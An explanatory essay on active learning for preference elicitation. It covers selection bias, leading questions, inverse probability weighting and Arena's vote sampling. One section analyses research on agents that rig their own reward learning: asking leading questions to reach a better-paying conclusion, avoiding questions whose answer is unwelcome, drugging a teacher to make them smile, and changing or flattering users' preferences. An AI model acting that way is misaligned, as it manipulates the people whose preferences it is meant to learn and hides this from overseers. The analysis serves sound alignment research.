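Moral judgements are especially hard to model because psychologists disagree about how people make them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten daily sessions. Many changed how much weight they gave to the patients' characteristics from one session to the next. For some repeated pairs, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

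Keswani and colleagues simulated people with these kinds of inconsistency. They fitted a linear model to between 5 and 50 answers and tested its predictions on 1,000 new pairs. The model scores each option by a weighted sum of its features. They compared random queries with two active methods. The Bayesian method picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, and the boundary method picks the pair whose two options have the closest scores under the fitted model. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

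| How the person differs from the model | When active queries did better than random ones | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change during the session | 5 features, with the Bayesian method | 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 answers; sometimes worse than random |
| Uses if-then rules, such as "over 50" | Many features, with a slight lead for the Bayesian method | Few features; sometimes worse than random |
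| The weight of one feature depends on another | Few such interactions | Many interactions |
| Uses features that the model lacks | Few missing features | Many missing features |
| Makes errors when comparing the final scores | The Bayesian method, even with large errors | The boundary method, with large errors |
| Feature weights vary from question to question | Very little variation | Almost any larger variation |

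A change in preferences can hurt an active agent more than one that asks random questions, because the active agent chooses its next questions based on answers that no longer apply. Noise in comparing the final scores matters less when the options are far apart, so an agent can learn to ask more useful questions. But if the weights vary, a larger difference between the options also makes the person's answer vary more, which may be why choosing the pair carefully helped so little.

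When the model was wrong in these simulations, active queries more often lost their advantage over random ones than performed clearly worse than them. This result is milder than that of Sloman and colleagues, but Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, while Sloman and colleagues used a measure that also penalises overconfidence. A model that gives an answer a 95% probability when the true probability is 60% is overconfident, but it still predicts the more probable answer. Both studies used simulated people, so neither shows how often real preferences differ this much from the models.

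### Adding random queries

Sloman and colleagues suggest including some exploratory queries to protect against a wrong model. In the running example, suppose half the queries come from random occasions and the other half still follow the 80% rule. Then 65% of all queries fall at work, and the one-rate estimate converges on 0.69. This reduces the bias but does not remove it. Weighting the answers by their selection probabilities would recover the true rate of 0.60.

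Random queries are more useful if the analyst also examines them separately. A hundred answers from random occasions would give an estimate of about 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05. This is more than three standard errors below the 0.78 from the actively chosen queries, so the analyst would know that something was wrong.

The agent can also take the target population into account when it chooses each query. Tang, Sloman and Kaski's method multiplies a query's expected information gain by a factor that is lower if the query would make the mix of queries less representative of that population. When they fitted a straight line to a curve, the method did better than choosing queries at random or by information gain alone.

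A second version also favours queries whose effect on the estimate should offset the model's existing errors. It had the lowest error in all three tests: fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples. But in the last two, it chose the least representative queries of any method. Tang and colleagues conclude that generalisation error depends on more than how closely the queries match the target population. They did not test the method on human preferences.

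### Checking and extending the model

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show how to test the Bradley-Terry model on existing comparisons. They estimated each player's score from one part of the data, then added these scores as extra predictors to a Bradley-Terry model of the rest. If the model is right, the scores should not improve the fit more than chance would. They rejected the model on all eight datasets they examined, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of language models. For Chatbot Arena, however, they used a variant of the test on about 1.5 million comparisons, and a test on that scale can detect errors too small to matter in practice.

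If the model fails a check, the obvious response is to add what it lacks. An assistant that estimates separate rates for work and leisure would converge on 0.9 and 0.3, and then report the correct overall share of 0.60, under any rule that has it keep asking in both contexts. Keswani and colleagues suggest allowing for interactions between features by default, with a penalty that removes those the data do not support. With neural networks, which are far more flexible, active learning bias can even improve predictions.

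Language-model researchers have tried similar remedies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a second, more complex model of preferences to improve the accuracy of the usual, simpler one. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to DPO so that it can represent scores the language model cannot. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with ordinary DPO and to 39% with their version. Their version learned more from the same data, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mix of pairs.

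A more flexible model needs more data. On seven of the eight datasets in the Elo study, models with a single score per player predicted best, even though the tests had rejected the Bradley-Terry model. Most players had too few matches for the richer models to estimate their extra parameters well. According to the study, a single score per player can also give an inconsistent ranking if opponents are chosen arbitrarily, even when the players have a true order. When an agent learns preferences, the options it asks about are like the opponents in a match, and its selection rule determines which ones are paired.

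In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) define the target of the ranking independently of any model, such as each option's average win rate against all the others over a given population of prompts. They then estimate the preference probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods and apply a correction that limits how much errors in those estimates affect the ranking. With this target, B would come first in the three-option example however often the agent compared each pair. The method still requires that answers are missing at random and that every pair has some chance of being selected in every context.

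## Can the question itself change the answer, and can an agent exploit that?

An analyst who ignores the selection rule also assumes that asking a question does not alter later answers. Questions can violate that assumption or make answers harder to model. A question can make the answer noisier. A user choosing between replies of 100 and 105 words can hardly tell them apart and will pick almost at random. A question can also change the answer without changing the preference. If the assistant asks, "You'd like a short reply, wouldn't you?", some users will say yes even though they would prefer a long one. Asking can also change the preference itself. After many questions about length, a user may start to mind long replies that never bothered them before.

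A response model can account for extra noise and the effects of wording and order if it gives the right probability of each answer, given the exact wording of the current question and those before it. The selection factor then cancels as usual. A change in preference is harder to handle because there is no longer a single θ to estimate.

### Questions that are hard to answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally plausible, so it splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between those two.

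The robot in this example uses volume removal, a popular criterion that favours queries whose answers the robot cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this criterion. People can only answer such a query at random, yet it scores as highly as a query whose answer depends entirely on what the person wants. Expected information gain screens out this noise, so the first query scores zero bits and the second scores one. Robots that used expected information gain learned faster in simulations, and users found their questions easier.

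Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". Their model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. If options A and B score a and b, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (a − b))) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + (a − b))),

and the rest of the probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the scores match and 22% of the time when A leads by two points.

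As with annotators of unknown reliability, noise distorts the estimates if the response model misspecifies it. If tired readers judge long documents with only half their usual sensitivity, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model will estimate a two-point difference between options as one point. An agent that asks mostly hard questions would therefore underestimate how strongly people hold their preferences.

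### Telling people what to look at

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm tries to control what people consider when they answer. A person first shows the robot how to carry a mug of coffee. From these demonstrations, the robot works out which features the person taught poorly, such as the distance between the mug and people nearby. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks them to focus on those features when choosing between them.

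The robot changes its response model to match the request. Each feature l has a weight wₗ, which the robot wants to learn, and an attention level βₗ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₗ βₗ wₗ dₗ)),

where dₗ is the difference between A and B on that feature. Without a request, every feature has the same positive β. With one, the robot sets β to zero for every feature it did not name, so it assumes that the person ignores them completely.

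People asked to consider only one feature may not comply. Suppose movement A is one point better than B on distance from people but two points worse on distance from a laptop. Someone who considers only people picks A 73% of the time. Someone who cannot help considering the laptop too sees A as one point worse overall and picks it 27% of the time. A robot that assumes compliance would conclude that the second person wants hot coffee closer to people. Its criterion for choosing questions gives it no reason to avoid such pairs, because it treats the laptop as irrelevant to the answer.

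The simulated people in the study were programmed to comply with requests. Even so, the standard method performed worse in the long run with requests than without them, because the answers no longer showed how important the named features were compared with the rest. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 participants, who answered ten queries per task. Requests significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and improved it more when the robot also discarded what the demonstrations had taught it about the neglected features. However, the researchers gave the participants their objectives and did not measure what they paid attention to. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

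### Interviews by language models

Language models can now interview people and make up follow-up questions as they go. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether such interviews change people's answers to ordinary survey questions. They randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five groups and asked about legal status for undocumented immigrants and about tariffs. The first group discussed each issue with an AI interviewer before answering a multiple-choice question about it. The second answered first and then had the interview. The third answered and then explained why in response to a fixed prompt. The fourth only answered the multiple-choice questions, and the fifth only had the interview.

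People who had the interview first supported legal status more, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). There was no such effect for tariffs. This group also saw a different introduction to the multiple-choice question, which asked them to summarise their thoughts now that they had talked the issue through. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the interview from that of the introduction.

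The order also affected the reasons people gave. Tariff supporters were more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first, and more likely to mention domestic production if the multiple-choice question came first.

Austin and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions at the end of the survey. The table shows, in percentage points with 95% intervals, how much more often people changed their answers than those who had answered only the multiple-choice questions.

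| After the first answer | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed "why" question | 6 (2 to 11) | 3 (−1 to 7) |
| AI interview | 13 (9 to 18) | 8 (4 to 11) |

The fixed question had perhaps half the effect of the AI interview on answers about immigration, so having to explain an answer seems to matter whoever asks. Answers that changed after an AI interview tended to move towards the ends of the scale, but the average shift was only 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs.

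Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary of the experiment, describes the interview as actively shaping people's opinions. The experiment shows that the interview changed people's answers within one session. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have remembered considerations that already mattered to them. Austin and colleagues see no clear way to decide whether the answer before or after an interview is the "true" attitude.

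The interviewer was instructed not to ask leading questions. It broke some instruction in about half the interviews, but nearly always by asking two questions at once. An automated check found that it corrected people in about 6% of interviews and pushed back in about 5%, and a closer look suggested that both figures were too high. A fairly neutral interviewer can therefore affect later answers.

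### Questions that lead the witness

*SparkMe* (2026), a study of language-model interviewers, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or passes judgement on the person's answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how much such questions can distort memory. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked most of them 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of the five was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers had supposedly left their car, although they had come on foot. The remaining participants, a control group, skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test.

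| How people received the misleading questions | False memories at once | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with their answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading points. The researchers had instructed the language model to confirm and elaborate on whatever the participant said, which an ordinary interviewer would not do. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so this agreement probably misled participants more than the chat format did.

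The researchers could count the memory errors in this experiment because they had the video, but there is often nothing comparable to check an answer about preferences against.

Some of these effects are easy to reduce. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that these interviewers can randomise the order of questions and answer options. Suppose listing an option first adds 0.3 points to its score. An option with a true lead of one point then wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. In random order it wins 73% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected without an order effect. An agent that always listed it first would estimate its lead at 1.3 points. Random order corrects the average over many queries, though it doesn't correct for leading wording. Any single answer still depends on the order, so the log should record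 it.

### The average belief stays where it was

An agent that chooses its own questions could, in principle, choose ones that lead to the conclusion it would like to reach. With a correct response model, it cannot expect to move its belief in any particular direction. Let p(θ) be its belief before query q. It expects answer y with probability

p(y | q) = Σ_θ p(y | q, θ) p(θ),

and its belief after that answer is

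p(θ | y, q) = p(y | q, θ) p(θ) / p(y | q).

To find its average belief after the query, weight each possible posterior by the probability of the answer that leads to it:

Σ_y p(y | q) p(θ | y, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, θ) p(θ) = p(θ) Σ_y p(y | q, θ) = p(θ).

The first step cancels p(y | q), and the last holds because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. The result does not depend on q. It applies again after every answer, so no adaptive sequence of queries can shift the average either. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The post *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates it with a coin that has been tossed and covered. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain how it landed, but cannot know in advance what it will see.

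Like calibration, this is an average over the prior: for one particular user, a good question should move the belief towards the truth.

### A leading question with the wrong model

Suppose half of all users prefer short replies, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that a new user prefers them. A neutral question gets a "yes" from 90% of users who prefer short replies and 10% of those who don't. A leading question also gets a "yes" from 90% of users who prefer short replies, but from 60% of those who don't.

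With the leading question, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of users say yes. The correct belief after a "yes" is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. But an assistant that assumes the question was neutral uses 90% and 10% instead, so its belief rises to 0.9.

| | Neutral question | Leading question, correct model | Leading question, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say yes | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Belief after "yes" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
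| Belief after "no" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average belief afterwards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The proof fails in the last column because users give the answers with one set of probabilities and the assistant interprets them with another.

An assistant with the correct model would rarely choose the leading question. The entropy formula gives that question an expected information gain of 0.09 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for the neutral one.

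More answers make the error worse. Suppose a user who prefers long replies answers ten separate leading questions and says yes to six, the expected number. Under the wrong model, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the user prefers short replies by nine, and each "no" divides them by nine. The final odds are 81 to 1, a belief of 0.99 that the user prefers short replies. Under the correct model, the same answers give a belief of 0.04.

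### When one conclusion pays better

A mistaken response model becomes more dangerous if the agent scores higher for reaching a particular conclusion. Short replies take less work to produce, so suppose the assistant's score is ten times its final belief that the user prefers short replies, plus its belief that they do not. The neutral question gives an average score of 5.5. The leading question with the wrong model gives 10 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 7.3. Among users who prefer long replies, the assistant's average belief that they want short ones rises from 0.18 to 0.58.

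An assistant that also used the wrong model to plan its questions would miss this opportunity, because it would expect only half of users to say yes. The problem arises if the part of the system that chooses questions can predict answers better than the rule that interprets them. Training by trial and error could produce this mismatch, because the program would learn that certain wordings tend to precede high scores while the formula for updating beliefs stayed as the designer wrote it.

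A correct model removes the incentive only when the score is proportional to the belief. Suppose the assistant earned a fixed bonus for each user it ended up believing had a more than 0.5 probability of preferring short replies. Even under the correct model, it would earn the bonus from 75% of users with the leading question and 50% with the neutral one. Designers therefore also need to check how the agent's score depends on its beliefs.

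### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while already trying to earn reward. They assume the agent can predict how the world will respond to its actions, including how people will answer its questions. A separate learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) at the end of a history h of actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties a good learning process should have.

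A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, meaning the facts about how the world works, and the agent's actions merely help it find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

A learning process is riggable if, at some point, the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise it is unriggable. The wrong-model assistant's process is riggable because its expected belief is 0.50 if it asks one question and 0.70 if it asks the other.

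The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker brings a reward of ten, and success as a doctor brings a reward of one. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child expects the parents to answer.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
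|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child already knows that they disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child cannot make banking more likely on average by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the career still depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines it.

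Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As in the proof for the average belief, the agent's probability for each environment stays the same when averaged over future observations, and so does its probability for each reward function. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same best policy.

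This equivalence can require strange reward functions. To match the child's unriggable process, if both parents would say "banker", the reward function has to be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is the average of the banker's and doctor's rewards. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers these cases equally likely, and their average reward function is the banker's reward.

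An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that its reward will favor a win for white is one-half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

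### An agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. The money was worth ten points to a banker, the stethoscope was worth one point to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1 points. Until the agent asked a parent, it gave each career a probability of one-half. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her.

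| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own measure | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four equally likely combinations | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

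In the first case, the ordinary agent could predict the mother's answer but still had to make the trip before the answer counted. In the second, it avoided asking because the answer would have stopped it from valuing the money. An assistant that expects an unwelcome answer could also avoid asking, and an analyst reading its log would find no misleading question.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer fixes a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the process would have reached under that policy. For the assistant, this could be the answer the user would have given to a neutral question from a fixed script. A leading question can only provide evidence about that answer, not change it, and the assistant still needs a correct response model to interpret the evidence.

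The method requires the designer to specify the default and its meaning in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback because developers often want to correct an agent after seeing how it behaves.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a different objection. Suppose an agent's reward function counts how often its teacher smiles, and nothing that happens can change this function. The learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The two properties protect how the agent settles on a reward function, but they do not guarantee that the function is good or stop the agent from manipulating the person to satisfy it.

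### When asking changes what people want

Questions that change preferences can also shift an agent's average belief, even if its response model is correct. Suppose half of users prefer short replies, and a question about length makes one in five of the others switch to short ones. The share who prefer short replies rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and an agent with a perfect model can predict this rise. Its belief about what users want now then averages 0.6, while its belief about what they wanted before the question still averages 0.5. The designer has to decide whether the agent should learn users' preferences from before the question or after it.

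Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which each action can change both the world and the person's reward function. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He initially values seeing them at −100, but the first exposure makes him a believer who values each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment, converting him yields a net gain from the third step.

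Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count and find a flaw in each. Five of them show the range.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent may gain by changing them, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections to the change count for nothing |
| Those the person has at the start | The agent may prevent the person from changing their mind |
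| Those the person would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help the person develop better ones |
| All that the person might come to have, each of which must favour the agent's policy at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

They suggest that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles judging by final preferences, because annotators compare responses after reading them. A model may then earn more reward by persuading or flattering the annotator.

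Counting only initial preferences would prevent the assistant from getting credit for changing users' preferences, but it does not remove every incentive to influence people. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An agent that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. A shorter planning horizon rules out slow manipulation, but it does not reliably help either. Clickbait can be the best choice for a system that looks only one step ahead, because the loss of trust comes later.

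These small, invented examples show what an agent could gain from influence, but not how often deployed assistants seek it. They also depend on what counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's reward function develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. By that standard, even a neutral interview is influence if it leads someone to reconsider what they want. A strict ban on influence could therefore stop an agent from asking useful questions, and it would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or therapist.

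## How do known selection probabilities correct the estimate?

An analyst can correct for an unrepresentative mix of queries by giving more weight to answers the agent was less likely to seek. This method, called inverse probability weighting, uses each query's selection probability, which is the chance that the rule would pick that query given the recorded history.

Suppose the assistant that sends 80% of its queries to work picks the context at random before each query. Out of 100 queries, about 80 are at work and 20 are in leisure. The user picks the short reply 72 times at work and 6 times in leisure. Each context makes up half of the target population, so an answer's weight is 0.5 divided by the probability of selecting its context.

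| Context | Answers | Short replies | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted short replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 80 | 72 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 50 | 45 |
| Leisure | 20 | 6 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | | 100 | 60 |

The unweighted share of short replies is 0.78. The weighted share is 60/100 = 0.60, which is the true share, even though the analyst still uses a single rate for both contexts.

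### Why the weights remove the bias

Let πₜ(x) be the probability that the rule picks context x for query t, given the history so far. Let s(x) be that context's share of the target population and μ(x) the user's true rate of picking the short reply there. If yₜ is 1 for a short reply and 0 for a long one, answer t contributes s(xₜ)yₜ/πₜ(xₜ) to the weighted total. Its expected value, given the history, is

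Σₓ πₜ(x) × [s(x)/πₜ(x)] × μ(x) = Σₓ s(x)μ(x).

The selection probability cancels and leaves the average over the target population. Without the weights, the expected value would be Σₓ πₜ(x)μ(x), which is 0.78 in the example and changes with the selection rule.

The cancellation works whatever questions and answers came before, so the rule may change its probabilities after each answer. The average contribution over a fixed number of queries is unbiased. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of queries, which usually makes the estimate steadier but introduces a small bias that shrinks as answers accumulate.

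Guo and Xu apply the same argument to fitted models. A maximum likelihood fit finds the θ at which a sum of terms, one per answer, equals zero. The weighted version divides each term by its selection probability:

Σₜ g(qₜ, yₜ; θ) / πₜ(qₜ) = 0.

Here g is the derivative of one answer's log-likelihood with respect to θ. For the Bradley-Terry model, g is proportional to the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. The solution converges to the θ that best fits the target population, even if the model is wrong and the mix of queries would otherwise affect the estimate.

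In the earlier example with three options, 60% of people rank them A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. Suppose 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% between A and C, and 10% between B and C. The unweighted Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead of B by 0.09 points. If each comparison is weighted by one over its probability of being selected, those between B and C get a weight of 10 and the others 2.2. The model then puts B ahead of A by 0.31 points, as it would if the agent had compared all three pairs equally often.

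### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate depend heavily on a few answers. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64.

The assistant's 100 weighted answers therefore give an estimate about as precise as 64 answers from random occasions would. The approximation is accurate if answers vary equally in both contexts. For example, if the user picked the short reply 60% of the time everywhere, the standard error would be 0.049 without weights and 0.061 with them, the same as for 64 unweighted answers. The weights would be unnecessary in this example because there would be no bias to remove.

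### What the analyst needs

The correction works only if the agent chooses queries at random and gives every query that matters to the target some chance of selection. If the assistant asks only at work, every answer has the same weight, and the estimate is 0.90 because weighting can't make up for the missing leisure answers.

The log must also contain the selection probabilities. An adaptive rule changes them after every answer, so the program should record each one when it makes the choice. This single number can stand in for information that the log leaves out. Recall the user who wants a short reply 80% of the time after a terse message and 20% after a longer one. Suppose the assistant asks after 18% of terse messages and 2% of longer ones, and both kinds are equally common. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 follow terse messages and include 720 short replies, while 100 follow longer ones and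 include 20. If each answer counts for one over its selection probability, the weighted share is

(720/0.18 + 20/0.02) / (900/0.18 + 100/0.02) = 5,000/10,000 = 0.50.

This is correct, although the analyst never saw the messages.

Finally, the program's choice of question must not depend on the unseen answer, once the analyst accounts for the information the program used to choose. A program normally meets this condition because it picks the question before the user answers. But the weights don't correct the bias described earlier from hurried users who dismiss questions, because the probability that the program asks is known and the probability that the user answers is not. Weights also can't fix a leading question, because they change how much an answer counts, not what the user said.

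### Mixing in random queries

Many active learning methods always pick the query with the highest score. That query then has a selection probability of one and all the others have zero, which leaves nothing to weight. The designer can fix this by making a small share of the choices at random. If there are K possible queries and the agent's own rule would pick query a with probability ρ(a), it can instead use

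π(a) = π_min + (1 − Kπ_min)ρ(a).

Every query then has a selection probability of at least π_min. The table shows this for an assistant that would otherwise ask only at work.

| Share of queries in random contexts | Chance of asking in leisure | Weight of a leisure answer | Approximate worth of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 50 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 10 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 2.5 | 64 |
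| 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 100 |

The third row is the 80% rule from the running example. With only 2% random queries, the estimate is unbiased over many sessions but nearly useless in any one of them, because it depends on whether the single expected leisure query happens and how the user answers it. So a minimum probability can satisfy the theory and still be far too small in practice.

### Weights for a pool of unlabelled items

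Active learning programs usually start from a fixed pool of unlabelled items and never ask about the same one twice. Earlier weighting methods mostly dealt with items arriving in a stream, or put each item back in the pool so the program could pick it again. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) introduced weighted estimators for sampling without replacement.

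Suppose the pool has N items and the program picks M of them. The loss Lₙ measures how badly a model predicts the label of item n, and the goal is to estimate the average loss over the whole pool. Let iₘ be the item picked at step m and qₘ the probability of picking it at that step. Items already picked have no chance of coming up again, so ordinary weights would miss them. Farquhar and colleagues add their losses back in:

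aₘ = L(iₘ)/(Nqₘ) + (1/N) Σ L(iₜ), summed over all earlier picks t < m.

On average, the first term equals what the remaining items contribute to the pool's average loss. The second term is exactly what the earlier picks contribute. Each aₘ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss, and the average of all M estimates is the "plain unbiased risk estimator", or PURE.

PURE gives early picks too much influence. If a program picks 10 items out of 100 uniformly at random, the first has a weight of 1.09 and the last 0.91, for no good reason. The "levelled" version, LURE, corrects this:

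LURE = (1/M) Σₘ vₘL(iₘ), where vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Every weight is one if selection is uniform or if the program labels the entire pool. If the first of the 10 picks was four times as probable as under uniform selection, its weight is 0.32, and if it was a quarter as probable, its weight is 3.73.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that both estimators are unbiased and that, under a mild condition, LURE varies no more than PURE. Weighting can make an estimate more precise than the ordinary average. If the program picked items with probabilities exactly proportional to their losses, either estimator would equal the pool's average loss after a single pick. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a program that favours items with high expected losses can get some of this benefit.

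### Why the correction can hurt a neural network

In tests with linear regression, Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights clearly improved predictions. With only a few labelled points, the weighted line was close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. Without the weights, the unusual points that the program had preferentially selected influenced the line too much.

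The next experiment used a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias in the estimated loss, with similar or lower variance. But networks trained with the weights had slightly worse losses and accuracy on new images. Variations on the experiment, including one with pictures of clothing, gave similar or slightly worse results.

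Two biases partly cancel when a flexible network learns from actively chosen items. An active learner picks hard items, so the unweighted average loss overestimates the average loss over the pool. But the network fits its training items better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Weighting by the selection probabilities removes only the first bias and leaves the second uncorrected. A straight line can hardly overfit, so it has almost no second bias to offset the first, and it benefits from the weights.

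This affects how the network learns but not how well the weights measure its performance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting when evaluating a finished model on actively chosen test items, because overfitting is no longer an issue then. For training, they expect weighting to be more useful when there is little overfitting or the data are highly imbalanced. Reward models are usually large networks, so they could have the same problem, although these experiments used images, not preferences.

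A later method does use weights to train language models on preferences. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine many comparisons labelled by an AI judge with fewer labelled by people. They use the human labels to estimate the judge's errors and subtract them from the DPO training objective. The human-labelled comparisons may involve different kinds of responses from the AI-labelled ones, so each is weighted by its pair's probability in the AI-labelled data divided by its probability in the human-labelled data. If each response in a pair is twice as probable in the AI-labelled data, the weight is four.

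In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the method performed almost as well as training on human labels alone. But it corrects both the judge's errors and the mix of responses, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### How Arena samples and weights its votes

Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, applies inverse probability weights to votes from the public. A visitor types any prompt, sees responses from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better one.

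*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the platform's first 240,000 votes. The platform favoured pairs of models with similar performance, whose order was harder to determine. Among a dozen models listed in the paper, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were paired in 3,053 battles, while a version of Gemini Pro and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were paired in only 30.

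They also developed an adaptive rule that picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote should narrow its confidence interval:

P(pair a) ∝ √(Vₐ/nₐ) − √(Vₐ/(nₐ + 1)),

where nₐ is the number of votes so far and Vₐ is the estimated variance. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. In a simulation based on past votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairs. For the Bradley-Terry scores, the saving was only from 17,200 to 16,400.

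Chiang and colleagues compute the scores by weighting each vote by one over the probability that its pair was chosen, so that every pair of models counts as if it were equally common. The weighting matters because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit Arena's votes exactly, as the earlier test of Elo ratings found, and without it the scores would depend on how often each pair was chosen. Their confidence intervals use a formula that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

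The sampling policy has since changed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading models more often. It favours the best models for the sake of user experience, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. That response was to critics who had complained, in a passage Willison quotes on his weblog, that Arena seemed to sample their open-weight model less than proprietary ones.

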